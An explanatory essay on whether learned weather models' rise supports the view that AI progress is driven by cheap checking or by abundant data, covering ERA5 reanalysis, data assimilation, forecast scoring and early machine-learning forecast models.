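# Machine-Learning Weather Forecasting as a Test of Whether Cheap Checking or Abundant Data Drives AI Progress

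## Two explanations of AI progress, and how weather forecasts are made and scored

Machine-learning weather forecasts come from models that learn from records of past weather. Weather services have long relied instead on physics-based forecasts, in which a supercomputer solves the equations of the atmosphere step by step. Most meteorologists treat the physics-based forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) as the standard of comparison. Between 2022 and 2025, learned models went from approaching those forecasts to matching or beating them on most of the usual scores. ECMWF put its own learned model into daily service in February 2025. ECMWF's *Machine learning for numerical weather prediction* (2025) reports that this model does better than the physics-based system on the vast majority of scores but clearly underestimates the strength of tropical cyclones.

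The episode bears on a wider dispute about why AI advances faster on some tasks than on others. According to the checking explanation, progress on a task depends mainly on how quickly, cheaply and objectively people or programs can check an answer. Checking means judging whether a proposed answer is good, without needing to know how it was produced. According to the data explanation, progress depends mainly on how many past examples with known answers exist.

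*The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026) lists medium-range weather forecasting and protein structure prediction among the scientific tasks on which neural networks now match or outperform established methods. The weather result seems surprising if AI progress depends mainly on easy checking, because nobody can check a ten-day forecast until ten days have passed, whereas a computer can test a piece of code in seconds.

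Weather services keep records, which resolves part of the puzzle. A model built today can produce a forecast for a date in 1998 using only information from before that date, and a program can immediately score it against what happened. Meteorologists call this a hindcast. It is harder to say whether the records helped by providing ready-made checks or by providing examples to learn from, and the answer depends on what each explanation claims.

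### The checking explanation

Jason Wei, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, gave the explanation its best-known form in 2025 in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He observes that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. Solving a sudoku takes many trials, but checking a solution takes very little effort. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but it would take years to find out whether the diet does a population any good. Wei's verifier's law states that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check.

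Five properties make a task easy to check in Wei's sense. People agree on what a good solution is (objective truth). A check takes seconds (fast), and many checks can run at the same time (scalable). The result closely matches the solution's real quality (low noise), and a slightly better solution gets a slightly better score (continuous reward). These properties matter because a neural network learns through a very large number of small adjustments, each of which needs a signal about how good the last attempt was. A task with all five properties yields many informative signals per hour.

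As evidence, Wei cites benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. Nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei partly concedes, a test that is hard to score would be unlikely to become popular. A list of popular benchmarks therefore contains almost no hard-to-check tasks to compare with the easy-to-check ones. Most benchmarks also come with a set of worked examples, so abundant data could explain many of the same successes.

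Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reached a similar position from the history of computing. In *Verifiability* (2025), he argues that older software automates what a programmer can specify, while neural networks automate what somebody can check. A task suits neural networks if the AI can practise it. This requires an environment that is resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can mark each attempt. Developers can adjust a network directly against the score, or they can use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and shifts towards the kind that earn a reward. Karpathy calls learning by imitation a weaker method. Learned weather models combine imitation with direct adjustment, since they learn to reproduce recorded weather by being adjusted against a score.

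Karpathy later loosened the claim. In an April 2026 talk, *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, he attributed the uneven abilities of language models to a combination of "verifiable" and "labs care", because companies build training environments for tasks that pay and leave many other checkable tasks alone. He also told a story suggesting that data matters. OpenAI's models improved a great deal at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Karpathy said this was because someone had added a huge amount of chess material to the training text. Chess results were just as easy to check before, so if the story is right, the improvement came from more data, not easier checking. Karpathy was repeating something he saw on the internet, so the story is more an illustration than a finding.

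*The Verifiability Gap in Production Engineering* (2026), by the engineer Dave Beckett, weighs the two explanations directly for software operations. Beckett asks why language models that write good code still struggle to change the structure of a large database while customers are using it. The usual answer is that too few examples of such work exist to train on. Beckett agrees that examples are scarce but thinks it matters more that the work lacks the feedback loop of ordinary coding, where tests run in seconds. The argument is plausible, but nobody has run the experiment that would confirm it. Operations work is short of both examples and quick checks, so either could explain the weakness.

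Some writers make a different claim about checking, that it lets people trust AI's results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, ranks fields by the strength of their automatic checks. Proof assistants, programs that confirm every step of a mathematical proof, rank highest, followed by executable tests, then physical experiments and simulators, and finally an AI model's opinion of its own work. According to the survey, people can rely on results in mathematics because "the domain donates a free, sound oracle". *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes an economic version of the claim, that people can safely hand over a task when AI does it for less than a worker's wage and the cost of checking the result stays below a bound. These claims are about using an answer once it exists, so they could both be true even if checking had little to do with how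 fast AI improves.

### The data explanation

The data explanation is older. Alexander Wissner-Gross set it out in 2016 in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short essay in Edge that compared the ages of the key algorithm and the key dataset at the time of six well-known AI advances. Speech recognition reached human level in 1994 with a ten-year-old algorithm and a three-year-old collection of recorded texts. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 with a fourteen-year-old planning method and a six-year-old collection of 700,000 grandmaster games. Google's breakthrough in translation in 2005 used a seventeen-year-old method and text gathered that same year. The other cases were IBM's Watson at the quiz show Jeopardy!, Google's image classifier of 2014 and DeepMind's Atari player of 2015. On average, the algorithm was about eighteen years old and the dataset less than three. Wissner-Gross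 concluded that a lack of datasets might have held the advances back.

Six famous successes are weak evidence on their own. The essay leaves out datasets that existed for decades without leading to any advance, and people may build a dataset because they already sense that a problem is ready to be solved. The Atari example is also questionable because its "dataset", the Arcade Learning Environment, would ordinarily count as an automatic checker. It is a collection of more than fifty games that a program can play and that keep score.

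The same thing happens in a more recent version of the argument, Freethink's 2025 essay *There are no new ideas in AI*. The essay ties each of four breakthroughs to a new source of data: labelled images for deep neural networks, the text of the web for large language models, human ratings for chatbots, and automatic checkers such as calculators and compilers for reasoning models. Its best evidence is an attempt to replace the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers spent about a year altering a rival design in hundreds of ways and ended with a model that performed about as well as the original transformer when trained on the same data. This suggests that the data limited performance. But once checkers count as data, the claim that progress follows data is almost impossible to disprove, and it is no longer an alternative to the checking explanation.

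The checking explanation also borrows from the data explanation. Founder Collective's *Asymmetry of Verification*, an investor's account of a later talk by Wei, lists five questions for predicting where AI will improve fastest, and one of them is whether data is abundant. For example, AI translates well between the fifty most widely used languages but poorly into Tlingit, an indigenous language of North America with few written texts. The investor treats this shortage of text as a checking problem, because nobody can check Tlingit translations at scale. One could equally say that a fluent speaker can check a sentence in moments and that the problem is a lack of examples.

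Within meteorology, the people who make the data tend to favour the data explanation. Umberto Modigliani, a director at ECMWF, credits "decades of trusted data and shared infrastructure" in ECMWF's *Powering the AI weather revolution*, and says that better algorithms are only part of the story. The data in question is chiefly ERA5, ECMWF's gridded reconstruction of the weather since 1940. Most of the leading learned models train on it, and ECMWF's *Machine learning for global reanalysis* article|

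*Machine learning opens new opportunities for global reanalysis* attributes the rapid rise of AI forecasting "to a large extent" to open data such as ERA5. ECMWF produces ERA5 and has an interest in its reputation. ECMWF's history of the subject also lists faster computers, better software and accumulated experience with neural networks.

Manso and colleagues at MIT collected 2,507 comparisons from 268 papers across the sciences in which researchers ran two methods on the same task. They sorted the comparisons by whether AI did better or worse and cost more or less. AI was both better and cheaper in 38.3% of comparisons in the Earth and space sciences, the highest share of any group of fields. The share was 21.7% in the physical modelling sciences, where AI faced almost the same mix of rival methods. The team kept only papers that reported a performance score, so the existence of a score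 cannot explain the gap. They suggest that the structure of the tasks, the maturity of the older methods or the learnability of the data might. They did not measure the size of the archives or the speed of scoring. Since 2020, 41% of AI methods have performed worse than the scientific computing methods they were compared with.

### Hassabis's conditions

In his Nobel lecture of December 2024, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, listed three things that make a problem suitable for AI: a massive space of possible solutions, a clear objective to optimise against, and "either lots of data and/or an accurate and efficient simulator". The objective corresponds to checking, so his list draws on both explanations. The last condition treats data and simulators as substitutes, which fits DeepMind's record. Its Go program learned by playing against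 itself, with the rules of the game as a perfect simulator. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, had no such simulator and learned from about 170,000 shapes that laboratories had worked out over decades and stored in the Protein Data Bank.

AlphaFold also had a contest to aim at, CASP, which has tested the best prediction systems every two years since 1994. Hassabis shows that the winning scores barely improved for a decade before DeepMind entered in 2018. The field had an objective test and a growing archive during that time, so the two together did not guarantee progress. DeepMind made machine learning a main component of its system, then redesigned the system for the 2020 contest.

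The protein and weather archives were both created for purposes other than training AI. *Framework for an AI-Ready ARPES Community Database* (2026), a proposal by physicists for a shared archive of their own measurements, points out that the Protein Data Bank "was not created for AlphaFold" but because structural biologists needed a lasting common record. If the data explanation is right, AI will do well next in the sciences that have archives like these, and there are not many. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) notes that most scientific fields have nothing like AlphaFold's abundance of data, and that the data they do have is scattered in incompatible formats.

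### Stored outcomes and reusable checkers

A record of past weather is both data and a set of answers for checking forecasts. Wei describes how, in general, much of the work of checking can be done in advance. A competition answer is trivial to check with the answer key, and a program is quick to check if somebody has already written good tests. Past weather also removes the wait for the outcome. A forecast for 3 March 1998 could not be checked until that day, but a model run today on data from before that date can be checked against the record immediately.

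Developers can score any number of forecasts against the recorded weather for a date, but doing so adds no new dates. Forty years of records with one forecast start per day give 14,610 dates, and fewer independent cases than that, because one day's weather resembles the next. Scoring ten thousand models against these dates takes only more computing. With enough repetition, though, a model begins to fit chance features of those days. Developers guard against this by keeping some years out of training, but this protection weakens if they repeatedly use the same held-back years to choose between models.

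A reusable checker, unlike a set of stored outcomes, works on new problems. The rules of Go determine who won a game that nobody has played before, and a proof assistant can check a proof of a newly posed theorem. A system that generates new problems and checks its own attempts can therefore keep training for as long as it has computing power. Test cases for programming exercises count as stored outcomes, because someone has to write new tests for each new exercise.

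Stored outcomes have the advantage of containing the right answer, which a pass-or-fail check does not provide. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes the general point that knowing whether an output is correct does not tell you what the correct output is. When a learned weather model makes a training forecast, the record shows how far off the forecast was at every point on the map and in which direction, so one date can teach the model far more than a single pass or fail.

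Delayed results need not prevent training if enough past results are available. Weather models, for example, can train on a large archive of past weather instead of waiting for new outcomes. A Founder Collective writer argues that AI will remain bad at tasks such as venture capital, where the result of a decision appears ten years later and the training signal "arrives too late to be useful". But the results of older decisions are already known. If investing stays hard for AI, a likelier reason is that there are few past investments, their results depend heavily on luck, and the conditions of one decade do not return in the next.

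A simulator lies somewhere between the two. A physics-based model could provide new dates by generating as many years of artificial weather as needed, but a model trained on that weather would learn the simulator's version of the atmosphere, including its errors.

The predictions of the two explanations differ most clearly when either the data or the scoring changes and the other stays the same. Suppose developers keep the scoring the same but train one model on forty years of weather, another on twenty and a third on five. The data explanation predicts a marked loss of skill at each cut. The checking explanation, taken strictly, predicts a small one, because a program can still score forecasts for five years of past weather instantly, objectively and as often as anyone likes. Now suppose developers keep all forty years but make the scoring noisier, make it reward the wrong thing, or improve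 it. The checking explanation predicts that the models will get better or worse as the scoring does, while the data explanation predicts little change because the examples are the same.

A defender of the checking explanation can fairly object to the first test, because cutting a year from the archive removes a year of stored checks along with a year of examples. The test can still show whether the size of the archive limits forecasting skill. If skill drops steeply as years are removed, the archive is the limit, and more scoring of the same dates will not make up the loss. Comparing kinds of forecast also helps, especially when their archives are equally long but one kind's outcomes are much harder to score.

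### How a physics-based forecast is made

A physics-based forecast, which meteorologists also call numerical weather prediction, starts with observations from sources such as weather balloons, buoys and satellites (Shenolikar, Ruti and Chung 2025, in the magazine *Eos*). These measurements are unevenly spread, arrive at different times and contain errors. Many are also indirect. For example, a satellite records radiation, from which temperature and moisture have to be inferred.

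Data assimilation turns the measurements into a complete picture. The system begins with a short forecast from a few hours earlier, which supplies a value everywhere, and corrects it towards the new observations. How far it moves depends on how much error it expects on each side. In the simplest case, with one temperature at one place, the rule is

analysis = first guess + K × (observation − first guess), where K = b² / (b² + r²),

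with b the typical error of the first guess and r the typical error of the instrument. Say the first guess is 10 °C with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer reads 12 °C with a typical error of half a degree. Then K = 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and the corrected value is 11.6 °C. A real system does this for many millions of values together and spreads each correction to neighbouring places and related quantities. The result is the analysis, a gridded estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment. A reanalysis such as ERA5 applies one fixed version of this procedure to past decades.

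The computer steps forward in time from the analysis. The equations for fluid motion, heat and moisture give the rate at which wind, temperature, pressure and humidity change at each grid point. The computer multiplies that rate by a short interval, adds the result to the current state, and repeats. In symbols, x(t + Δt) ≈ x(t) + Δt × F(x(t)), where x is the state of the atmosphere and F(x) is its rate of change. The equations cannot directly represent clouds and gusts smaller than a grid cell, so modellers add approximate formulas for their average effect.

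The time step must be short, or the calculation becomes unstable. ECMWF's system has 137 vertical levels and uses 9-minute steps, so a ten-day forecast takes 1,600 steps. The run takes around half an hour on about 50 supercomputer nodes. Learned models typically advance 6 hours at a time, so they cover the same ten days in 40 steps. Once trained, they need only a couple of minutes on a single graphics processor.

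Chaos limits both methods, because small errors in the starting state grow until they spoil the forecast. As a rough example, if errors double every two days, an initial error of a quarter of a degree becomes 8 degrees after ten days, and halving the initial error extends the forecast by only two days. Errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow much faster and spread to larger features, so even very precise observations would not extend the forecast indefinitely. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks. Because of chaos, forecasters also run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states whose spread shows how uncertain the outlook is.

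### How forecasts are scored

Meteorologists score forecasts by comparing them with what happened, which they call forecast verification. The comparison may use station measurements or the analysis for the date being forecast, which is itself an estimate. They report scores by lead time, which is how far in advance a forecast is made. A forecast made on Monday for Thursday has a lead time of three days.

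The most common score is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome across all places. On a global grid, the average gives less weight to points near the poles because grid cells are smaller there. The following invented temperatures, in degrees Celsius, show the calculation for four places of equal weight. The last column is climatology, the usual temperature for the place and time of year.

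| Place | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Climatology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 13 | −1 | 12 |
| B | 15 | 13 | +2 | 14 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 0 | 12 |
| D | 20 | 22 | −2 | 17 |

The squared errors are 1, 4, 0 and 4. Their average is 2.25, and the RMSE is 1.5 degrees. A forecast that was perfect at three places and 3 degrees wrong at the fourth would have the same RMSE, because squaring makes one large miss count as much as several smaller ones.

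Whether an RMSE of 1.5 degrees is good depends on how hard the day was to forecast. A skill score accounts for this by comparing the forecast with a reference, often climatology or a rival system. Using climatology as the forecast in the table gives errors of −1, +1, +3 and −5 and an RMSE of 3. One common skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's RMSE to the reference's, in this case 1 − 1.5/3 = 0.5. A perfect forecast scores 1, one as accurate as the reference scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Some researchers use mean squared errors instead, which gives 1 − 2.25/9 = 0.75 for the same forecast, so skill scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same formula and reference.

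The anomaly correlation measures whether a forecast has the right pattern of departures from normal. To calculate it, forecasters subtract climatology from both the forecast and the outcome, multiply the two departures at each place, add up the products, and divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared departures. In the table, the forecast departures are 0, +1, −3 and +3, and the actual ones are +1, −1, −3 and +5. The products add up to 23 and the sums of squares are 19 and 36, so the anomaly correlation is 23 / √684, or about 0.88. The maximum is 1, and forecasters conventionally treat 0.6 as the lower limit of a useful forecast. Halving every forecast departure would leave the score unchanged, so it does not penalise forecasts for understating how far conditions will depart from normal.

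RMSE can reward forecasts of weather that cannot happen. For example, a storm might be equally likely to strike either of two towns, bringing winds of 20 metres per second to one and leaving the other calm. A forecaster who picks a town is exactly right half the time and wrong by 20 at both towns the other half, for an average squared error of 200. A forecaster who predicts 10 for both towns is always wrong by 10, for an average squared error of 100. The second forecast gets the lower RMSE, even though the storm cannot bring winds of 10 to both towns.

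Once chaos has erased all information about the starting state, a forecast of realistic weather is in effect a random draw from the possible weather of the season. Its RMSE settles at √2, or about 1.41, times that of climatology, because both the draw and the real outcome vary. A forecast that fades towards the seasonal average settles at the climatology value. Training a model to minimise squared error therefore encourages smoother maps as the lead time grows, and ECMWF counts such smoothing among the features that inflated the measured skill of early learned models. Ensemble scores, such as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), reduce this effect by evaluating a set of forecasts together, on how close they are to the outcome and how well their spread matches the real uncertainty.

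## The ERA5 archive: past weather as training answers and as a test

Researchers usually score learned weather models against ERA5, the same reanalysis most of the models train on. Its values are estimates that ECMWF computes by fitting a physics-based model to billions of observations. This method determines both what a network can learn from the archive and what a good score against it means.

### From observations to a complete record

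*The ERA5 global reanalysis* (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, 2020) lists more than 200 satellite instruments and types of conventional measurement among the inputs. The conventional measurements come from land stations, ships, buoys, weather balloons and aircraft. ERA5 uses about 750,000 observations a day for 1979 and about 24 million a day by January 2019, and satellites supply most of the increase. Over those forty years it uses 94.6 billion observations. For 1940, long before weather satellites, Hersbach (2023) reports about 17,000 a day.

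ECMWF combines the observations by four-dimensional variational assimilation (4D-Var), in which the fourth dimension is time. The system works through the record in 12-hour windows, from 09:00 to 21:00 and from 21:00 to 09:00 UTC. A short forecast from the previous window supplies a first guess of the atmosphere at the start of the new one, and the physics-based model runs forward from that guess. At the time and place of each observation, the system calculates what the instrument would have recorded if the run were right. For a satellite, it calculates how much radiation the model's atmosphere would give off. The system then adjusts the starting state and runs the model again, to find a run that fits the observations throughout the window without moving too far from the first guess.

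In simplified form, 4D-Var looks for the starting state x that makes this cost as small as possible:

J(x) = (x − g)² / 2b² + Σ (yᵢ − Hᵢ(x))² / 2rᵢ²

Here g is the first guess and b its typical error, yᵢ is an observation with typical error rᵢ, and Hᵢ(x) is the reading that a model run starting from x predicts for that instrument. In the earlier thermometer example, the first guess was 10 °C with an error of 1 degree, and the reading was 12 °C with an error of half a degree. The formula gives 8 at the first guess, 2 at the reading, and its minimum, 1.6, at 11.6 °C. In the real calculation, x contains many millions of numbers. Tables of how errors at different places vary together replace b and r, and an extra term corrects for instruments that consistently read too high or too low.

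Because Hᵢ includes a model run, an observation can correct the estimate of the atmosphere at an earlier time and in a different place. Suppose a thermometer in Berlin at 15:00 reads warmer than the run predicted, and in the run that air was over Hanover at 09:00. The smallest correction that brings the run closer to the reading is then to warm the air over Hanover at 09:00. Similarly, satellite measurements of drifting moisture and cloud correct the estimated winds in places where no instrument measured wind.

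ERA5 stores the result for every hour, at points about 31 km apart and on 137 levels from the ground to about 80 km up. Most users download a smaller version on a regular grid of 0.25 degrees of latitude and longitude, which takes up about a petabyte. ECMWF also runs ten coarser assimilations, nine of them with small random changes to the observations and the model, and uses the spread among the ten to estimate ERA5's uncertainty.

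### One frozen system for every year

ECMWF updates its operational system about once or twice a year, according to *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a public benchmark for learned weather models by Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues. A collection of its daily analyses would therefore mix changes in the weather with changes in the software. ERA5 avoids this by applying one version of the system, which ECMWF used between March and November 2016, to every year of the record.

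ECMWF built ERA5 on behalf of the European Union, chiefly to monitor the climate. *Global reanalysis* (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, 2019) also describes uses in forecasting, such as judging whether ECMWF's forecasts are improving and providing starting states for hindcasts. Production began in early 2016, and ECMWF published the complete record from 1979 in January 2019. It released data for 1940 to 1958 in March 2023 (Hersbach, ECMWF newsletter, 2023). According to ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026), a successor, ERA6, is in production and due in 2027.

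One production run completed six to nine days of weather per day of computing, so running forty years in sequence would have taken four to seven years. ECMWF instead ran several periods in parallel and joined them. Some joins are visible in the data. For example, temperatures high in the stratosphere jump on 1 January 2000 because ECMWF changed the error statistics that the assimilation relied on.

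ECMWF used the same software for every year of ERA5, but the observing network improved over time, so the later years are more accurate. *The Rise of Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2023), by Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues at ECMWF, explains that developers train only on the years from 1979 onward because the earlier years became available recently and contain very little satellite data. Developers therefore use about half of the 80-year archive.

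### Answers partly made by a physics model

Each ERA5 value combines observations with a forecast, and their relative weight varies by place and year. In his expert notes for the Climate Data Guide's *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis*, Hersbach recommends using the spread of the ten assimilations to see where observations dominate and where the physics model does. He warns that the spread probably understates the uncertainty.

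A network trained to reproduce ERA5 therefore learns partly from a physics-based model. *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* (2026), an interview study, quotes an observational meteorologist at a technology company who calls this "a model training a model". Some interviewees concluded that machine-learning models were at best efficient simulations of the physics-based ones.

That conclusion goes too far where observations are plentiful. In every window, the observations correct the physics model's forecast towards the real atmosphere, and ERA5 records the corrected state. For example, the physics model runs too cold in the lower stratosphere, and on average the observations warm it. A network trained to predict the corrected state learns the physics model's forecast plus the usual correction, so it can become more accurate than the physics model. Where observations are scarce, there is little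 correction to learn, and the interviewees' description fits. Some developers now train on raw observations to avoid depending on the physics model.

Rainfall is ERA5's best-known weakness. ERA5 takes in ground-based rainfall measurements only from the United States, and only from 2009, and its rainfall figures come from the physics model's short forecasts. In *An evaluation of ERA5 precipitation for climate monitoring* (2022), Lavers, Simmons and colleagues compared these figures with daily measurements at 5,637 stations between 2001 and 2020. ERA5 generally overestimated rainfall, and its errors were largest in the tropics. It usually put extreme rainfall in the right area but could not reproduce the highest totals.

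Strong local winds are another weakness. When the storm Lothar crossed western Europe in December 1999, ERA5's central pressure was within 1 hectopascal of the reported value at 10:00 and 11:00, but the strongest gusts in ERA5 reached 42 metres per second, while instruments in the Black Forest area recorded 59. Up to twice a year, ERA5 contains impossible surface winds of around 300 metres per second, usually near mountains. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) describes a clearly unphysical error in ERA5's air temperatures near the ground, which researchers found using GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind.

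These faults are harder to notice when one archive supplies both the training answers and the test, because a network scores better if it copies ERA5's excess tropical rain. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI weather and climate models, uses ERA5 for both training and testing, though it acknowledges that observations poorly constrain ERA5's rainfall and some of its climate trends. Weather stations offer a more independent test, and Ben Bouallègue and colleagues used them to score temperature forecasts in Europe. But stations are unevenly spread, and a thermometer measures one spot, while a forecast value represents an area about 28 km across.

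### How many examples the archive holds

Rasp and colleagues list several leading models that train on the years 1979 to 2017, a span of 14,245 days. *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* (2025) notes that most models use only the states at 00:00, 06:00, 12:00 and 18:00 UTC. That makes 56,980 examples, while using every hour would make 341,880. AlphaFold, by comparison, learned from about 170,000 protein structures.

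Successive states are so alike that the 39 years contain far fewer independent examples than states. As a rough guide, if the global weather counts as new only after two weeks, the usual limit of day-to-day forecasting, they contain about 1,000 independent states. If five days are enough, they contain about 2,850.

Each state is very large, though. A 0.25-degree grid has 1,440 points around each of 721 circles of latitude, or 1,038,240 points. A model that predicts five quantities, such as temperature and humidity, at 13 heights produces 65 maps of that size, or about 67 million values. Nearby points are also alike, so this figure overstates the information in a state. But the weather in distant regions is largely separate, and the same physical laws apply everywhere, so a low-pressure system over the North Pacific and another over the Southern Ocean on the same day are two examples of how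 such systems develop. If each area 2,000 km square counts as one example, the globe has about 130, and 1,000 independent global states provide about 130,000.

The archive is therefore a small record of global weather patterns but a fairly large record of local behaviour. It is weakest on rare events. An event that strikes a given place once a decade occurs there about four times in the archive's 39 years, so a network has to learn about it mostly from other places.

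### Scoring a year of forecasts in an afternoon

Because ERA5 already contains the outcomes, researchers can test a model on a whole past year at once. WeatherBench 2 uses 2020, with ten-day forecasts starting at midnight and noon each day, for a total of 732. Running the same test in real time would take a year and ten days. GraphCast takes about a minute per forecast on a single specialised chip, so it can complete the test in about 12 hours, or about four hours on three chips. A 2022 model by Ryan Keisler takes about a second per forecast and could finish in about 12 minutes.

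Training depends on the archive even more. At each step the network predicts a state of the atmosphere, usually six hours ahead, and the training program compares the prediction with the archived state. Without an archive, a developer would get only four such comparisons a day and would need 39 years to collect as many as one pass through the 1979–2017 data provides.

Meteorologists used hindcasts before learned models existed. ECMWF has run ten-day hindcasts from ERA5 states with the frozen 2016 model. Because that model never changes, its hindcasts show how hard each year's weather was to predict. ECMWF compares its current forecasts with them to distinguish real improvement from an easy year.

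A hindcast from ERA5 is slightly easier than a real forecast. The ERA5 state for midnight uses observations up to 09:00, nine hours after the forecast's supposed start, while the operational system has only three hours of later observations. GraphCast's developers tested how much this matters by comparing forecasts started at midnight and noon with forecasts started at 06:00 and 18:00, when ERA5 also includes only three later hours. The midnight and noon forecasts had up to 5% lower RMSE.

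### Weather against the criteria for easy checking

The table uses Wei's five properties and Karpathy's three conditions to compare a developer who has ERA5 with one who has to wait for each outcome.

| Condition | With the archive | Without the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth (Wei) | Mostly met: agreed scores, but doubtful values for rain | Mostly met: instruments record what happened |
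| Fast (Wei) | Met: seconds per forecast | Not met: the wait equals the lead time |
| Scalable (Wei) | Met: thousands of dates at once | Partly met: many models at once, but one new day per day |
| Low noise (Wei) | Largely met: a test can average over a year or more | Met only after months of waiting |
| Continuous reward (Wei) | Met: an RMSE can take any value | Met |
| Resettable (Karpathy) | Met: a model can retry any past date | Not met: each day comes once |
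| Efficient (Karpathy) | Met: many attempts per hour | Not met |
| Rewardable (Karpathy) | Met: a program computes the score | Met |

Weather meets three of the eight conditions without any archive: objective truth, continuous reward and rewardability. ERA5 adds the other five, which concern how many checks a developer can make in a given time. Three entries in the table need qualification.

A forecast's measured error depends on which estimate of the weather it is scored against. WeatherBench 2 scores learned models against ERA5 but scores ECMWF's operational forecast against ECMWF's operational analyses. Scored against ERA5, the operational forecast would have an error from the start, because its starting state differs from ERA5's. The choice of record matters most in the first days of a forecast and for temperatures near the ground. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather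 Models for Extreme Events* (2026) evaluated models against both records and found broadly consistent results, although both records contain errors that the evaluation does not take into account.

Developers can average a model's score over hundreds of dates in the archive, which reduces the noise from any particular day's weather. Averaging does not correct flaws in the score itself, such as RMSE's tendency to favour smooth maps.

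Resetting is also less useful for weather than for a game. A program that replays a Go position can try a different move and reach a position nobody has seen. But a forecast has no effect on the weather, so every attempt to forecast a given date is compared with the same weather.

### Cheap checks or plain data?

Supporters of the checking explanation can argue that ERA5 matters because it is an answer key, which Wei says makes a task easier to check. Wei also argues that progress is faster in the digital world than in the physical world because iteration is quicker. By that reasoning, ERA5 turned weather forecasting from a physical problem, in which each trial takes days, into a digital one. Developers could then test a new design within hours, although the atmosphere and the standard scores stayed the same.

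Supporters of the data explanation can reply that scoring forecasts was routine long before machine learning. WeatherBench 2 took its scoring rules from the World Meteorological Organization and weather services such as ECMWF, whose work on reanalysis goes back to 1979. Physics modellers could check their forecasts against the same records, and they improved steadily but slowly. Hersbach and colleagues report that hindcasts with ERA5's 2016 system stay useful for up to a day longer than those with the 2006 system used for its predecessor, after ten years of development. This comparison is not quite fair to the checking explanation, because physics-based forecasts take little computing to score but a lot to produce. A 15-day forecast at ECMWF's full resolution takes 52 minutes on 64 supercomputer nodes, so a test year of 732 forecasts would occupy them for 26 days.

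A better argument for the data explanation is that ERA5 gives a network the correct values directly, whereas a checker alone would reveal them very slowly. A server that kept ERA5 secret and returned only the RMSE of each forecast sent to it would be a fast, objective and endlessly repeatable checker. A developer could work out the hidden weather by changing one forecast value at a time, but this would take about 67 million queries for each date. ERA5 itself provides all 67 million values at once, and a developer who has them can also check forecasts.

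Wei also separates tasks in which only one problem matters from tasks in which a system must handle new cases. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves solutions by guessing and checking, works on the first kind, where fitting the answer closely to the one problem does no harm. Weather forecasting is the second kind. A forecast for 1998 has no use in itself, so a good score on that year is valuable only if the model does as well on new days. That depends heavily on how varied the training weather was, and repeated checks on the same dates cannot add variety. The data explanation therefore better explains what limits a model once it has used the archive, and experiments that train on fewer years can test this directly.

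Neither easy checking nor abundant data explains why learned models did not come close to physics-based forecasts until 2022. ERA5's predecessor, ERA-Interim, dates from 2009 and offered analyses every six hours from 1979 onwards, on a grid of about 79 km. A developer in 2012 could have trained a network on some 48,000 of these states and scored its hindcasts against later years.

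## Pangu-Weather and why machine learning caught up around 2022

The physics-based forecasts that learned models had to match were improving every year. ECMWF has run its model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), since 1979. Meteorologists' rule of thumb is that such models gain about a day of lead time per decade, so a six-day forecast is now about as accurate as a five-day forecast was ten years ago. Hersbach and colleagues' hindcasts fit this rule, with a gain of up to a day between ECMWF's 2006 and 2016 systems. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues attribute the gains to many small improvements in the model, the supercomputers, the observations and data assimilation. Learned models took about four years to go from beating only the simplest baselines to matching the IFS.

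### From a toy network to FourCastNet

In one of the first attempts, the ECMWF researchers Dueben and Bauer trained what they called a toy model to forecast a single quantity, the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals (*Challenges and design choices for global weather and climate models*, 2018). This height, which meteorologists call Z500, is usually about 5.5 km. It is lower in low-pressure systems and higher in high-pressure systems, so a map of it shows the large-scale weather pattern. Meteorologists use it as a standard test of forecasts.

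The toy network worked on a grid of 1,860 points, 6 degrees apart. For each point it took the values in the surrounding 9-by-9 block and predicted the change over the next hour. The researchers then fed its predictions back in as inputs, a procedure called rollout, until they reached five days. The forecasts beat persistence, the assumption that nothing changes, on all five days, but beat a very coarse version of the IFS only at the start.

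In 2019 Jonathan Weyn's team trained a network on an older American reanalysis covering 1979 to 2010. Its forecasts for the Northern Hemisphere beat climatology up to five days ahead. In *WeatherBench*, Rasp, Dueben and colleagues (2020) reviewed the early studies and concluded that their methods were hard to compare without common data and scores. They therefore published a benchmark with ERA5 data on three coarse grids, two test years (2017 and 2018) and a main score, the RMSE of Z500 and of temperature about 1.5 km up. For reference, they also scored some simple forecasts, including one from a small neural network. At five days, the network did only slightly better than a forecast of the usual weather for that week of the year, and its error was more than twice that of the IFS.

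A month later, Weyn, Durran and Caruana (2020), in *Improving data-driven global weather prediction using deep convolutional neural networks*, projected the globe onto the faces of a cube, which distorts it less than a flat map does. Their network predicted only a few quantities but stayed stable for weeks and beat a coarse physics-based model. It was still less accurate than weather services' forecasts.

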